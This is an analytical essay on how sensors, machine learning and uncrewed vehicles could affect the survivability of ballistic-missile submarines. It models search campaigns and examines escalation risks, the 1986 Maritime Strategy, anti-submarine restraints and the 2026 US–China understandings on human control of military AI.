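Stefanick uses a simple hypothetical campaign to show how long a search could take. Five SSBNs patrol 3 million square kilometres, his rough figure for either the Russian or the Chinese bastions. Each stays in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States knows the boundaries. It sends ten SSNs, two to each area. Each SSN moves at 10 kilometres per hour and detects every SSBN within 10 kilometres, so its sweep width is 20 kilometres. There are no false alarms, and nobody interferes with the SSNs.

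Two SSNs together sweep 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 square kilometres an hour, or 9,600 a day. They would need 600,000 ÷ 9,600 = 62.5 days to cover their area once. If the SSBN moves, the random-search formula gives the probability of finding it after t days:

P = 1 − exp(−t/62.5)

The probability of finding all five is P⁵.

| Days | A given SSBN found | All five found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 30 | 38% | 0.8% |
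| 60 | 62% | 9% |
| 90 | 76% | 26% |
| 187 | 95% | 77% |
| 365 | 99.7% | 99% |

Stefanick rounds the time needed for a 95% chance to about 180 days. He rounds the chance of finding all five after 60 days to about 10%, and calculates a 28% chance that the hunters would have found only one or two by then.

A disarming strike needs a much faster search. Stefanick does not calculate how much faster, but we can work it out with the same formula. For a 95% chance of finding all five submarines within a week, the chance of finding each one must be the fifth root of 0.95, or about 99%. The exponent must rise from 7/62.5 = 0.112 to 4.6, which requires about 41 times the search rate. That would take 410 SSNs instead of ten, or a detection range of 410 kilometres instead of 10.

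At such a long range, the formula somewhat overstates the requirement, because each SSN would cover most of its area without moving. A perfectly systematic search for stationary SSBNs would have to finish in seven days instead of 62.5, so it would need only about nine times the original search rate, but even that would require a detection range of about 90 kilometres. Under spherical spreading, extending the range from 10 kilometres to 90 means overcoming about 19 decibels of extra loss, and extending it to 410 means overcoming 32. Sound trapped in a layer spreads more slowly, which would halve these figures, ignoring absorption and leakage.

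A 6-decibel gain, which is large for a software improvement, would double the detection range to 20 kilometres if sound spreads spherically. The chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from 9% to 45%, which would matter in a long war. The chance of finding all five within a week would rise from 0.001% to 0.03%. Machine learning could therefore make a slow campaign of attrition much more dangerous for SSBNs without making a disarming strike practical.

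The hunters also have to keep trailing each SSBN while they look for the others. Suppose an SSN trails its target for 20 days on average before losing it and having to search again. It would be trailing the target 20 ÷ (20 + 62.5) = 24% of the time, and the hunters would be trailing all five at once less than 0.1% of the time. If trails lasted 180 days on average, the hunters would be trailing all five 23% of the time. In practice, knowing a lost submarine's last position would make it easier to find again.

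### Which assumptions help which side?

Most of Stefanick's assumptions favour the hunter. Real sonar misses some targets and produces false contacts, and a hunter may waste days following an SSN mistaken for an SSBN. The 10-kilometre range is also generous against a slow submarine. Wang and colleagues estimated a range of only 1–6 kilometres for a towed array in the Miyako Strait. At 3 kilometres, it would take about 620 days to reach a 95% chance of finding each SSBN.

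Knowing the five individual patrol areas matters less than knowing that all five SSBNs are somewhere within the total area of 3 million square kilometres. Ten SSNs searching the whole area at random would find each SSBN at the same average rate as two SSNs searching only the fifth where it patrols.

The calculation also leaves out the hunter's best options. It assumes the search starts after the SSBNs have disappeared and the hunter has no clue where they went. An SSN waiting near a port could skip the search and start trailing immediately. If such attempts succeeded 95% of the time, the chance of picking up all five SSBNs would be 77% on the first day, the same as after six months of searching. Stefanick considers continuous trailing that begins in peacetime the most plausible way to threaten a fleet.

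Fixed arrays could help almost as much. If a seabed array located an SSBN to within 50 kilometres and the submarine stayed within that circle, two SSNs already nearby would have a 95% chance of finding it in about two and a half days. Fewer than 400 arrays, each with a range of 50 kilometres, could cover 3 million square kilometres, ignoring overlaps. That range is within Wang and colleagues' estimates for large seabed arrays. These figures make large fixed arrays a more realistic danger than small drones with short-range sensors, although the hunter would have to install and protect the arrays in its opponent's defended waters.

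Both options are demanding. If a navy needed three SSNs to keep one always on station, trailing five Russian and five Chinese SSBNs would take 30. The US Navy had 50 in service at the end of fiscal year 2022, compared with 96 in 1985. The Hoover Institution's *Submarines* says that about 40 of the 50 should be deployable but that maintenance delays keep the actual number lower. In a war, the same submarines would also have to protect aircraft carriers and supply ships and attack an invasion fleet.

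### Why home waters favour the defender

Stefanick's central argument is that new technology protects SSBNs sooner and more cheaply than it threatens them. A defender can connect seabed sensors to shore, recharge UUVs nearby and fly patrol aircraft under its own air defences. It can also use active sonar freely because, unlike an intruding SSN, it does not need to hide.

The defender can send an SSBN past friendly sensors to expose any SSN trailing it. Cold War analysts called this "delousing". It takes little searching, because the defender knows where its own submarine is and that any SSN trailing it must be somewhere behind it.

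Russia and China are building equipment for this kind of defence. Russia's Harmony project combines active and passive seabed sensors, reportedly with a control centre on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. A Russian design bureau has also advertised the Surrogat, a large UUV with a range of about 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine. Stefanick cautions that nobody outside Russia can confirm whether it works. China has many remote-controlled mines, which it could lay in the shallow approaches to its ports.

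Adding the defender to the campaign changes the result greatly. If the defender detects each SSN once every 30 days on average, and a detected SSN has to leave, few SSNs would find their targets in time. An SSN working alone would take 125 days on average to find its target, so it would have only a 19% chance of finding it before being detected. The chance that at least one of a pair succeeds is 35%, and the chance that all five pairs succeed is 0.5%, however long the campaign lasts.

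The defender's equipment can also be attacked. In a study for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Clark and Walton propose using uncrewed vehicles to map an opponent's sensors, mines and cables before a war. Other systems would then deceive, disrupt or destroy them so that American SSNs could get through. Stefanick cites an incident in which somebody cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network.

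Stefanick's claim about cost is a judgement, since he does not compare the two sides' budgets in detail. It is reasonable, because the hunter must bring everything over a long distance and keep it hidden. But it applies mainly to bastions, because a submarine in the open ocean is far from its owner's sensors and depends instead on quietness and a huge patrol area.

### Where the forecasts disagree

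| Source | Period | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| Bradbury and colleagues | To the 2050s | Broad scientific progress will produce new ways to detect submarines |
| Stupples | The 2030s | AI can combine many weak signals from a connected network |
| Sanchez | Coming decades | A new sensor matters only if it overcomes a present physical limit |
| Stefanick | The next 20 years and beyond | The defender can use each advance sooner and more cheaply |
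| Brookings | For now | Water limits what a network can do |

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different periods. SSBNs could remain secure until the mid-2040s, as Stefanick expects, and still become detectable in the 2050s. The sharpest conflict is over the 2030s. Sanchez considers it "highly unlikely" that a threat to SSBNs will appear in the coming decades, while Stupples thinks the oceans could become transparent within about ten years. Sanchez and Stefanick have the better evidence for this period because they check particular sensors against physical limits, and a network for the 2030s would have to use sensors that engineers already understand.

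Their method is less decisive for the 2050s, because nobody can calculate the range of a sensor that nobody has thought of yet. AI could also speed up research. If it made work on undersea sensing ten times as fast, 20 years of progress would take two, and forecasts based on past rates would be badly wrong. But faster research would also help the designers of quieter submarines and better decoys, and it would not make a submarine's magnetic field any stronger. The possibility of faster research is a good reason to doubt precise dates, but it does not by itself favour the side hunting submarines.

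The two sides also judge success differently. Bradbury and colleagues ask whether sensors can detect submarines, while Stefanick asks whether an attacker could find and track a whole fleet despite noise, decoys and attacks on its sensors. The ocean could therefore be transparent by Bradbury and colleagues' definition even if most SSBNs would survive a disarming strike.

### Large and small fleets

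American SSBNs are the hardest to threaten. Stefanick puts their patrol areas at about ten times the size of the Russian or Chinese bastions. The same ten hunters, searching for five SSBNs, would need more than five years to reach a 95% chance of finding each one. Russia and China also have fewer friendly bases near those waters than the United States has near the bastions. American SSBNs are most exposed when they leave port, so the US Navy protects them on the way to deep water.

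Russia's newest SSBNs may be nearly as quiet as American submarines. An American general described the Severodvinsk, a Russian attack submarine, as "very quiet, nearly on a par with ours", and US naval intelligence had assessed Russia's Borei-class SSBNs as only slightly noisier than that design. The Russian SSBNs' weak point is geography, because NATO territory has extended to within 200 kilometres of Russia's most sensitive northern submarine bases since Finland joined the alliance.

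Chinese SSBNs have been noisier. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged the Jin class easier to detect than Russia's Akula-class attack submarines, though Chinese sources say newer versions are quieter. If an SSN could detect them from 30 kilometres instead of 10, the hunters in Stefanick's campaign would have a 77% chance of finding all five in about two months. That would be a serious danger in a long war, but much too slow for a disarming strike. China's longer-range JL-3 missile also lets its SSBNs threaten more distant targets from defended waters. Sanchez's reassurance is limited to SSBN forces that are already survivable, so it applies less to the older Chinese boats than to the American fleet.

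Britain and France each have four SSBNs and keep at least one at sea at all times. Their submarines are quiet and can use large areas of ocean, but an attacker may have to find only one, whereas against a larger fleet it would have to find several. Suppose ten SSNs searched 10 million square kilometres for a single British SSBN, with the same 10-kilometre detection range. They would have about a 3% chance of finding it within a week. Those odds are poor, but they are around 2,500 times better than the chance of finding all five SSBNs in the bastion campaign.

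Each country also operates its SSBNs from one main base, Faslane in Scotland and Île Longue in Brittany, which gives a hunter an obvious place to wait. A Russian SSN there would face British or French defences and probably those of their allies. Sending a second SSBN to sea in a crisis would help greatly. If an attacker had a 20% chance of holding each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 4% chance of holding both.

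India's fleet is newer and still small. Britain and France need four boats to keep one at sea reliably, so India may have periods with none on patrol, when an attacker would not have to search the ocean. India's first SSBN carried missiles with a range of only about 700 kilometres, which would force it to patrol near its target. Longer-range missiles let Indian submarines stay closer to home and use more of the Indian Ocean. Over the next decade, another submarine or a longer-range missile could improve the survivability of a fleet like this more than any likely advance in an opponent's software could reduce it.

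## Could these capabilities raise the risk of nuclear war even if the submarines survive, and what could limit it?

These capabilities could raise the risk because governments act on what they believe about the safety of their submarines, and those beliefs can be wrong. A state that fears for its SSBNs may build more weapons, send submarines to sea early in a crisis or loosen its control over them, even if no enemy could find them. There is fair historical evidence that such fear leads states to build more weapons, but how a submarine hunt might lead to nuclear use is mostly conjecture. Navies can rarely check what another country's submarines are doing, so modest restraints are more realistic than a treaty.

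### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

*Tides of Change* (Zhao 2018), a study of China's SSBNs, divides strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability means that a peacetime incident is unlikely to set off a military crisis by accident, and that a state in a conventional conflict has no incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Arms-race stability means that states have no incentive to build up their nuclear weapons or the conventional forces that support them.

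In theory, SSBNs that can survive an attack improve both crisis stability and arms race stability. A government that is sure it can retaliate later can wait for better information, and it needs fewer spare weapons. But the two kinds of stability can conflict. If a state builds more SSBNs to feel safer in a crisis, its rival may see only a growing arsenal and respond by building more weapons or expanding its anti-submarine forces.

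### How fear can matter without real vulnerability

A planner cannot measure how likely an enemy is to find an SSBN, because the enemy keeps its methods secret. The planner has to assume a probability, and a cautious planner will assume a high one. Suppose the planner wants a 99% chance that at least one SSBN at sea survives, and treats each submarine's chance of survival as independent of the others'. Suppose also that the navy needs three submarines to keep one at sea, and that each carries 12 missiles, as China's Type 094 does.

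| Assumed chance that the enemy can destroy each SSBN | SSBNs needed at sea | Total fleet | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 6 | 72 |
| 30% | 4 | 12 | 144 |
| 50% | 7 | 21 | 252 |

The fleet in the last row is more than three times as large as the fleet in the first, although the enemy's real abilities are the same. Exaggerated publicity, such as the claim that AI could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, could therefore have real effects if planners believed it. A planner who expected one breakthrough to expose every submarine at once would get little reassurance from building more, and might invest in land-based missiles instead.

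In a crisis, the same fear could lead a government to send its SSBNs to sea early, especially if it keeps most of them in port, where they are exposed. If a navy with four Type 094s sent two more to join the one already on patrol, it would raise the number of missiles at sea from 12 to 36 within days. The navy might intend this purely as a precaution, but as Zhao points out, an adversary that saw the submarines leave could take it for preparation to attack and feel pressure to strike first. Zhao was writing when China's patrols were intermittent. The Pentagon has since judged that China probably keeps an SSBN at sea almost continuously. Near-continuous patrols reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the other submarines are still in port.

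A government that fears losing contact with its submarines might also authorise their crews in advance to fire under certain conditions. This practice, called pre-delegation, makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. China has traditionally kept very tight central control of its nuclear weapons, and Logan (2016), in *China's Future SSBN Command and Control Structure*, expected SSBNs to pose unique challenges to that approach. Submarines on patrol need to carry armed missiles to be useful, and they are hard to reach by radio. Zhao adds that heavy pressure on Chinese SSBNs from conventional forces could lead Beijing to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If it did, its adversaries would have more reason to hunt the submarines, adding to the pressure.

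### Which of these links have evidence behind them?

Some of the evidence for these links comes from the Cold War, and the rest is reasoning about what governments would probably do.

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Fear of an ASW breakthrough encourages new weapons | Historical, though other motives were also present |
| Worst-case beliefs shape war plans and fleets | Historical |
| A threat to SSBNs ties other warships to defending them | Historical |
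| A threat to SSBNs leads crews to practise launching faster | One Soviet launch, with the motive inferred |
| Fear of detection leads to pre-delegation | Conjecture, though pre-delegation has happened for other reasons |
| An adversary mistakes early dispersal for an attack | Conjecture |
| Attacks on other submarines lead to nuclear use | Conjecture, with a partial precedent in 1962 |

American fear of Soviet ASW in the 1960s exceeded the actual threat. Mendenhall describes the first American SSBNs as completely invulnerable to Soviet ASW in 1961. The Soviet Union then started major ASW programmes, which had limited success, but American officials worried seriously about a breakthrough. That worry, along with concerns about Soviet missile accuracy and missile defences, helped to prompt the STRAT-X study and the longer-range missiles that followed.

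A longer-lasting mistake concerned the Soviet Navy's purpose. According to Dismukes (2020), in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, the US Navy expected from the late 1940s until the mid-1980s that Soviet submarines would attack Atlantic shipping, as German submarines had in both world wars. But the Soviet Navy's main task was defence near home. Its submarines did not train against defended convoys, and it never held a large exercise with that aim. American planners still prepared for the attack they feared most, and in Dismukes's view they bought ships and weapons for battles that nobody intended to fight. Dismukes is not a neutral witness, because he directed a research group whose contrary advice the Navy ignored, but a 1974 US intelligence estimate also rated attacks on shipping as a secondary Soviet priority.

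Britain already practices a form of pre-delegation. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling SSBN commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Britain adopted this arrangement because it feared losing its leaders, not its submarines. The example therefore shows that a democracy will accept some delegation to keep its deterrent working, but not that better submarine detection would cause more delegation.

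### Hunting one submarine near another

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate conventional action leads to nuclear use that nobody planned at the outset. At sea, it could begin with ordinary tactical ASW. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the United States would want to sink Chinese attack submarines before they could sink its aircraft carriers. Some of those submarines would be in or near the waters where China keeps its SSBNs, so Chinese commanders might conclude that the United States was targeting their nuclear deterrent.

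Zhao gives several reasons why operations against China's attack submarines are hard to separate from operations against its SSBNs. The two kinds of submarine use the same bases, as they do in nearly every country except France. One class of Chinese SSN may be about as noisy as the Type 094 SSBN. The two kinds may also share communication systems, so an attempt to cut off the attack submarines could look like an attempt to prevent nuclear retaliation. Some Chinese commentators have proposed putting conventional missiles on SSBNs, which would give an enemy an ordinary military reason to sink them, but no such proposal had become policy when Zhao wrote.

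Logan (2023), in *China's Sea-Based Nuclear Deterrent*, considers the effect of a better Chinese SSBN force on stability mixed. It reduces the pressure on Chinese leaders to use their weapons before losing them. But it also extends the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces from land to sea, and it could make China less vulnerable to American nuclear threats and therefore more willing to risk a conventional war. This last possibility complicates the usual argument that secure submarines are good for peace.

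An automated tracker could make mistaken identity more or less likely, depending on its design. Many trackers only need to follow "a submarine", and a program trained on that category can't identify its target as an SSBN. Even a program with separate categories would make errors. Suppose four SSBNs are at sea near a bastion, and the program classifies 90% of SSBNs correctly and labels the rest as attack submarines. If a navy attacked every contact labelled as an attack submarine, the chance of attacking at least one SSBN would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With 99% accuracy, it would still be about 4%. Public classifiers are less than 90% accurate on unfamiliar merchant ships, although navies have other data and fewer submarines to tell apart.

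Better classification would not fully solve the problem, because the defender would not know the result. A Chinese commander who detects an American SSN 20 kilometres from a Chinese SSBN does not know whether the SSN's software has classified the SSBN correctly, or whether the SSN's captain has orders to leave SSBNs alone. Human crews may not be careful either. Zhao doubts that a commander who unexpectedly met an enemy submarine in wartime would try to work out whether it carried nuclear missiles before attacking.

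The closest historical case involved a conventionally powered submarine. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans considered this a mild warning and did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board later said that the captain, thinking war might have started, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him down. Other veterans have disputed parts of this account.

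### Uncrewed hunters

UUVs could add to the confusion. Commanders may take more risks with uncrewed vehicles, and Zhao expects UUVs to use active sonar more freely because being detected matters less for them. A defender that finds an unknown UUV near an SSBN has little time to determine whether it is measuring salinity or guiding an attack. Ignoring the vehicle might endanger the submarine, but seizing or destroying it might start a confrontation.

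In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while the American ship operating it protested, which is evidence that navies will interfere with uncrewed vehicles. Some Chinese analysts later described the seizure as a way to protect nuclear missile submarines. China returned the drone within a week, which suggests that governments can settle such incidents in peacetime. They might find it harder during a war, or if the vehicle carried a weapon.

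Horowitz notes that uncertainty about where undersea systems are and what they are for can make an opponent cautious, which strengthens deterrence. Zhao worries about the same uncertainty. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether the opponent has time to wait. A navy that encounters an unidentified UUV in peacetime can keep its distance, but an SSBN crew that suspects an imminent attack may not think it can.

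AI could also shorten the time people have to reconsider. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI-enhanced conventional weapons will speed up warfare and make inadvertent escalation more likely where nuclear and conventional forces are mixed. A later roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds the risks of accidents, miscalculation by machines and the loss of points at which a human could stop an escalation. It also suggests that the effects may change as people gain experience with the technology. Submarine warfare is slower than missile defence or air combat, and a hunt can last for days, so speed is probably a smaller danger here than misidentification.

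### The Maritime Strategy of 1986

The United States once made attacking Soviet SSBNs an explicit part of its strategy. From 1973 these submarines could hit American targets from waters near home, known as bastions, and the Soviet Union assigned much of the rest of its navy to protect them. It planned to hold their missiles back at the start of a nuclear war, as a reserve to deter further attacks and influence the peace. American naval intelligence did not accept that this was the Soviet plan until 1980–81. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, publicly announced the Maritime Strategy, under which American SSNs would enter the bastions and attack the SSBNs during a conventional war.

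The aim was to end any war in Europe on acceptable terms. NATO expected to be weaker on land and had threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. By sinking the Soviet reserve of missile submarines one at a time, the US Navy hoped to give Moscow a reason to stop before NATO reached that point. Critics immediately objected that threatening the other side's SSBNs risked dangerous escalation.

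Nobody can say who was right, because the war did not happen. The Soviet response in peacetime is also hard to interpret. In the interview *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, Dismukes tells Filipoff that the strategy changed little in Moscow because Soviet planners had expected such attacks for years. He also points to a reported test in August 1991, when a Soviet SSBN fired all 16 of its missiles under water in less than four minutes. He reads it as a message that a submarine under attack could launch before it sank. If he is right, the threat to SSBNs had encouraged the kind of haste that crisis stability is supposed to prevent. But the navy may have had other reasons for the test, such as proving that the missiles worked.

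### Should navies threaten missile submarines at all?

Supporters of strategic ASW argue that sinking SSBNs before they launch would reduce the number of warheads that land on cities, which is called damage limitation. In 2018 James Fanell, a former intelligence director for the US Pacific Fleet, told Congress that American submarines should follow every Chinese SSBN on patrol closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. Some American experts prefer sinking submarines to missile defence because missiles are harder to stop once they are in the air. Others argue that threatening SSBNs forces an enemy to use its attack submarines as guards, leaving fewer to attack American ships. Another argument is that the threat helps deter war, because a government that doubts its SSBNs will survive may be less willing to start one.

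Dismukes supported the mission in the 1980s as a better option than NATO using nuclear weapons first, but he now rejects it. He objects that damage limitation cannot work against Russia, because its land-based missiles alone could destroy the United States. Warhead numbers support his objection. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Chinese analysts once forecast that 57% of Russia's warheads would be on submarines. Even if that share of Russia's 1,550 were at sea, sinking every SSBN would leave about 670.

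Dismukes also thinks that success in strategic ASW would be dangerous. Russia has nuclear weapons designed for use against submarines, and the United States no longer does. If Russia were losing its SSBNs, its government might use these weapons, since an explosion at sea would kill few civilians and might split NATO. Dismukes therefore calls strategic ASW a mission where "failure is a better outcome than success". He has no direct evidence for this prediction of how Russia would respond. His case also relies on the view that Russia poses no threat to Western Europe, which many European governments have rejected since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

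The argument about numbers was weaker for China in 2018. By Zhao's count, China then had about 52 land-based launchers that could reach the continental United States and 48 on submarines, so destroying the submarines would have removed almost half. China has since built hundreds of missile silos, which makes damage limitation at sea less useful there too. The strongest remaining argument for the mission is its effect on the enemy's fleet and calculations before a nuclear war. Zhao says the effect of tying down Soviet submarines in the 1980s is unknown, and nobody has shown that the threat to those submarines prevented an attack.

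The dispute is therefore about how a government would react as it lost its SSBNs. Supporters of deliberately targeting them expect it to become more cautious, and opponents expect it to become desperate. Either could happen, and the same government might react one way early in a war and the other way later. Given the damage if the opponents are right, they seem to have the better case on deliberate targeting. They have no equally good answer to the problem of attack submarines operating near SSBNs.

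Official American policy is less clear than it was in 1986. Stefanick finds no explicit plan to threaten SSBNs in recent high-level strategy documents. But in 2018 a Navy spokesman spoke of using submarines "to deny bastions to the Russians", and the head of US Pacific Command said China's armed SSBNs "must be countered". Stefanick notes that the commander's remark could refer to missile defence, strategic ASW or both. A Chinese planner who assumed the worst would probably not take it to mean missile defence alone.

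### Better sensors as reassurance

The same technology can also make a crisis less dangerous if, as Stefanick expects, it does more to protect SSBNs than to threaten them. A navy that could reliably check for an intruding SSN would have less reason to send its SSBNs out early or give their captains more authority, and it could protect them with fewer warships. Chinese analysts cited by Zhao proposed two escort groups to get SSBNs safely into the Pacific in a crisis. The two groups would need at least 24 destroyers and frigates, about 30% of the 79 that China had in 2018.

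This benefit depends on the sensors giving few false warnings. Suppose a state has five SSBNs at sea, none of them being trailed, and its warning system falsely reports a follower for each one on 5% of days. If the errors are independent, the chance of two or more warnings on any given day is about 2.3%, and the chance of at least one such day in a 30-day crisis is about 50%. Leaders who saw two of their five SSBNs apparently being followed might think a coordinated attack had begun. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% a day would cut the 30-day chance to under 1%.

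The risk also depends on how the defender responds to a correct warning. An SSBN that quietly moves away from an intruder makes escalation less likely, whereas sending ships and aircraft to attack the intruder could start the war that the SSBN was meant to deter. Zhao worries about the second response, particularly in the South China Sea, where other countries could see China's efforts to protect its SSBNs as an attempt to control the area. Better sensing therefore makes deterrence more stable mainly when it helps submarines avoid an encounter.

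### What could governments restrict, and could anyone check?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scholars proposed formal limits on ASW, including sanctuaries for SSBNs, caps on deployed attack submarines, and bans on active sonar and large networks of underwater microphones. Zhao reports that neither government endorsed them. Some would have been very hard to verify, some conflicted with freedom of navigation or legitimate civilian activity, and some would have helped one side more than the other.

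Those objections still apply, but not equally to every proposal.

| Restraint | What it would restrict | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| SSBN sanctuary | Foreign ASW forces in an agreed area | Ships and aircraft mostly, submarines only sometimes |
| Ban on trailing | Following an SSBN | Hardly, because a good trail goes unnoticed |
| Cap on attack submarines | Total numbers, whatever their mission | Largely, by counting them in port and under construction |
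| Ban on active sonar | Sending out sound to search | Often, because the sound carries far |
| Restraint near bastions | Large ASW deployments without a clear tactical purpose | Partly, from visible ships and aircraft |
| Incident channel | Nothing | Each side can see whether the other answers |
| Human authority over attacks | Letting software decide to fire | Hardly, because the rule operates inside the weapon or command system |

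A sanctuary would address the danger most directly. The defender could enforce it with its own sensors, but not very reliably. In the earlier campaign example, the defender detected each intruding SSN once every 30 days on average, so it would have only a 28% chance of detecting an SSN that entered for 10 days. A government that complained about a violation would also reveal something about its sensors. If the agreement broke down, the hunter would know where to search. The sanctuary could also shelter attack submarines as well as SSBNs. It would be especially difficult in the South China Sea, which has busy shipping routes and several countries around it.

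The measures that are easiest to check would also restrict activities that don't threaten SSBNs. A cap on attack submarines would limit their use against warships and in gathering intelligence, and countries with long coastlines or many allies would object. A ban on active sonar would hamper a convoy defending itself against a quiet conventional submarine. A ban on trailing would restrict only the behaviour that threatens SSBNs, but a country could break it secretly for years. UUVs would make verification harder because they are small enough to hide easily and a software change can give them a different task. Baker expects UUVs to alter the prospects for arms control and undermine efforts to reduce nuclear risks.

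For these reasons Zhao recommends starting with unilateral steps. The United States could say publicly, or at least tell Beijing privately, that it will not conduct strategic ASW against China. China could not verify the promise, but U.S. political leaders could use it to direct the Navy's training and spending. Washington has been reluctant to make such a promise, partly because its allies might doubt its willingness to defend them if it openly accepted that China could always retaliate.

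Compliance with Zhao's more specific proposals would be easier to observe. The United States could avoid large ASW deployments in the South China Sea when it has no aircraft carriers or other valuable ships there to protect. If carriers were present, the deployment would have an obvious defensive purpose. The United States could also avoid disrupting communication systems that Chinese SSBNs and attack submarines share. China would notice a loss of contact, though it might not know whether the cause was jamming or a fault. In return, China could promise not to let its attack submarines imitate the sound of SSBNs. Each navy would give up some tactical advantage under these limits, and commanders would press to abandon them in a long war.

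Existing rules for encounters at sea offer limited help. In 2014, 21 Pacific countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which sets out how ships and aircraft should communicate and keep a safe distance. A submerged submarine would reveal its position by using the code's radio, light, flag and sound signals, and a UUV may not be able to respond to them. Zhao suggests that the United States and China first agree on the legal status of uncrewed vehicles and when another state may interfere with them, and that their militaries rehearse possible encounters in tabletop exercises. Agreeing on such rules would not require either side to disclose where its submarines are.

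### The US–Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China made written commitments on AI in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses AI. The clauses are otherwise nearly identical, and neither mentions submarines or defines an incident.

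The outcome of the November meeting in Shenzhen is less firm. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This is one official's account, and Voice of America (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*) reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), but that phrase is broader and vaguer. Bessent's quoted remarks do not mention submarines,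 and neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The incident channel could help at sea if the two governments decided that it covers uncrewed vehicles. Suppose an American UUV malfunctioned and collided with a Chinese SSBN. A quick message that the vehicle was unarmed and off course might keep Beijing from treating the collision as the start of an attack. But the US Navy would have to admit that it had a vehicle there, China would have to admit where its SSBN was, and each would have to believe the other. The channel would work best if officials had agreed beforehand on short messages that reveal as little as possible, such as a request to stay clear of an area for a few hours.

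A rule on human authority might not prevent a mistaken attack on an SSBN. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but an attack on an SSBN would probably use a conventional torpedo, which that commitment does not cover. Bessent's wording might cover it, if both sides counted sinking a submarine as a "major military action". Even then, a human could approve an attack on an SSBN that the computer had wrongly labelled an attack submarine. To reduce that risk, the person giving the order would need to know how likely the target is to be an SSBN, and have instructions to hold fire unless that chance is very small. Some attack submarines would escape as a result, so a navy would have to decide before the war how many it was willing to let go.
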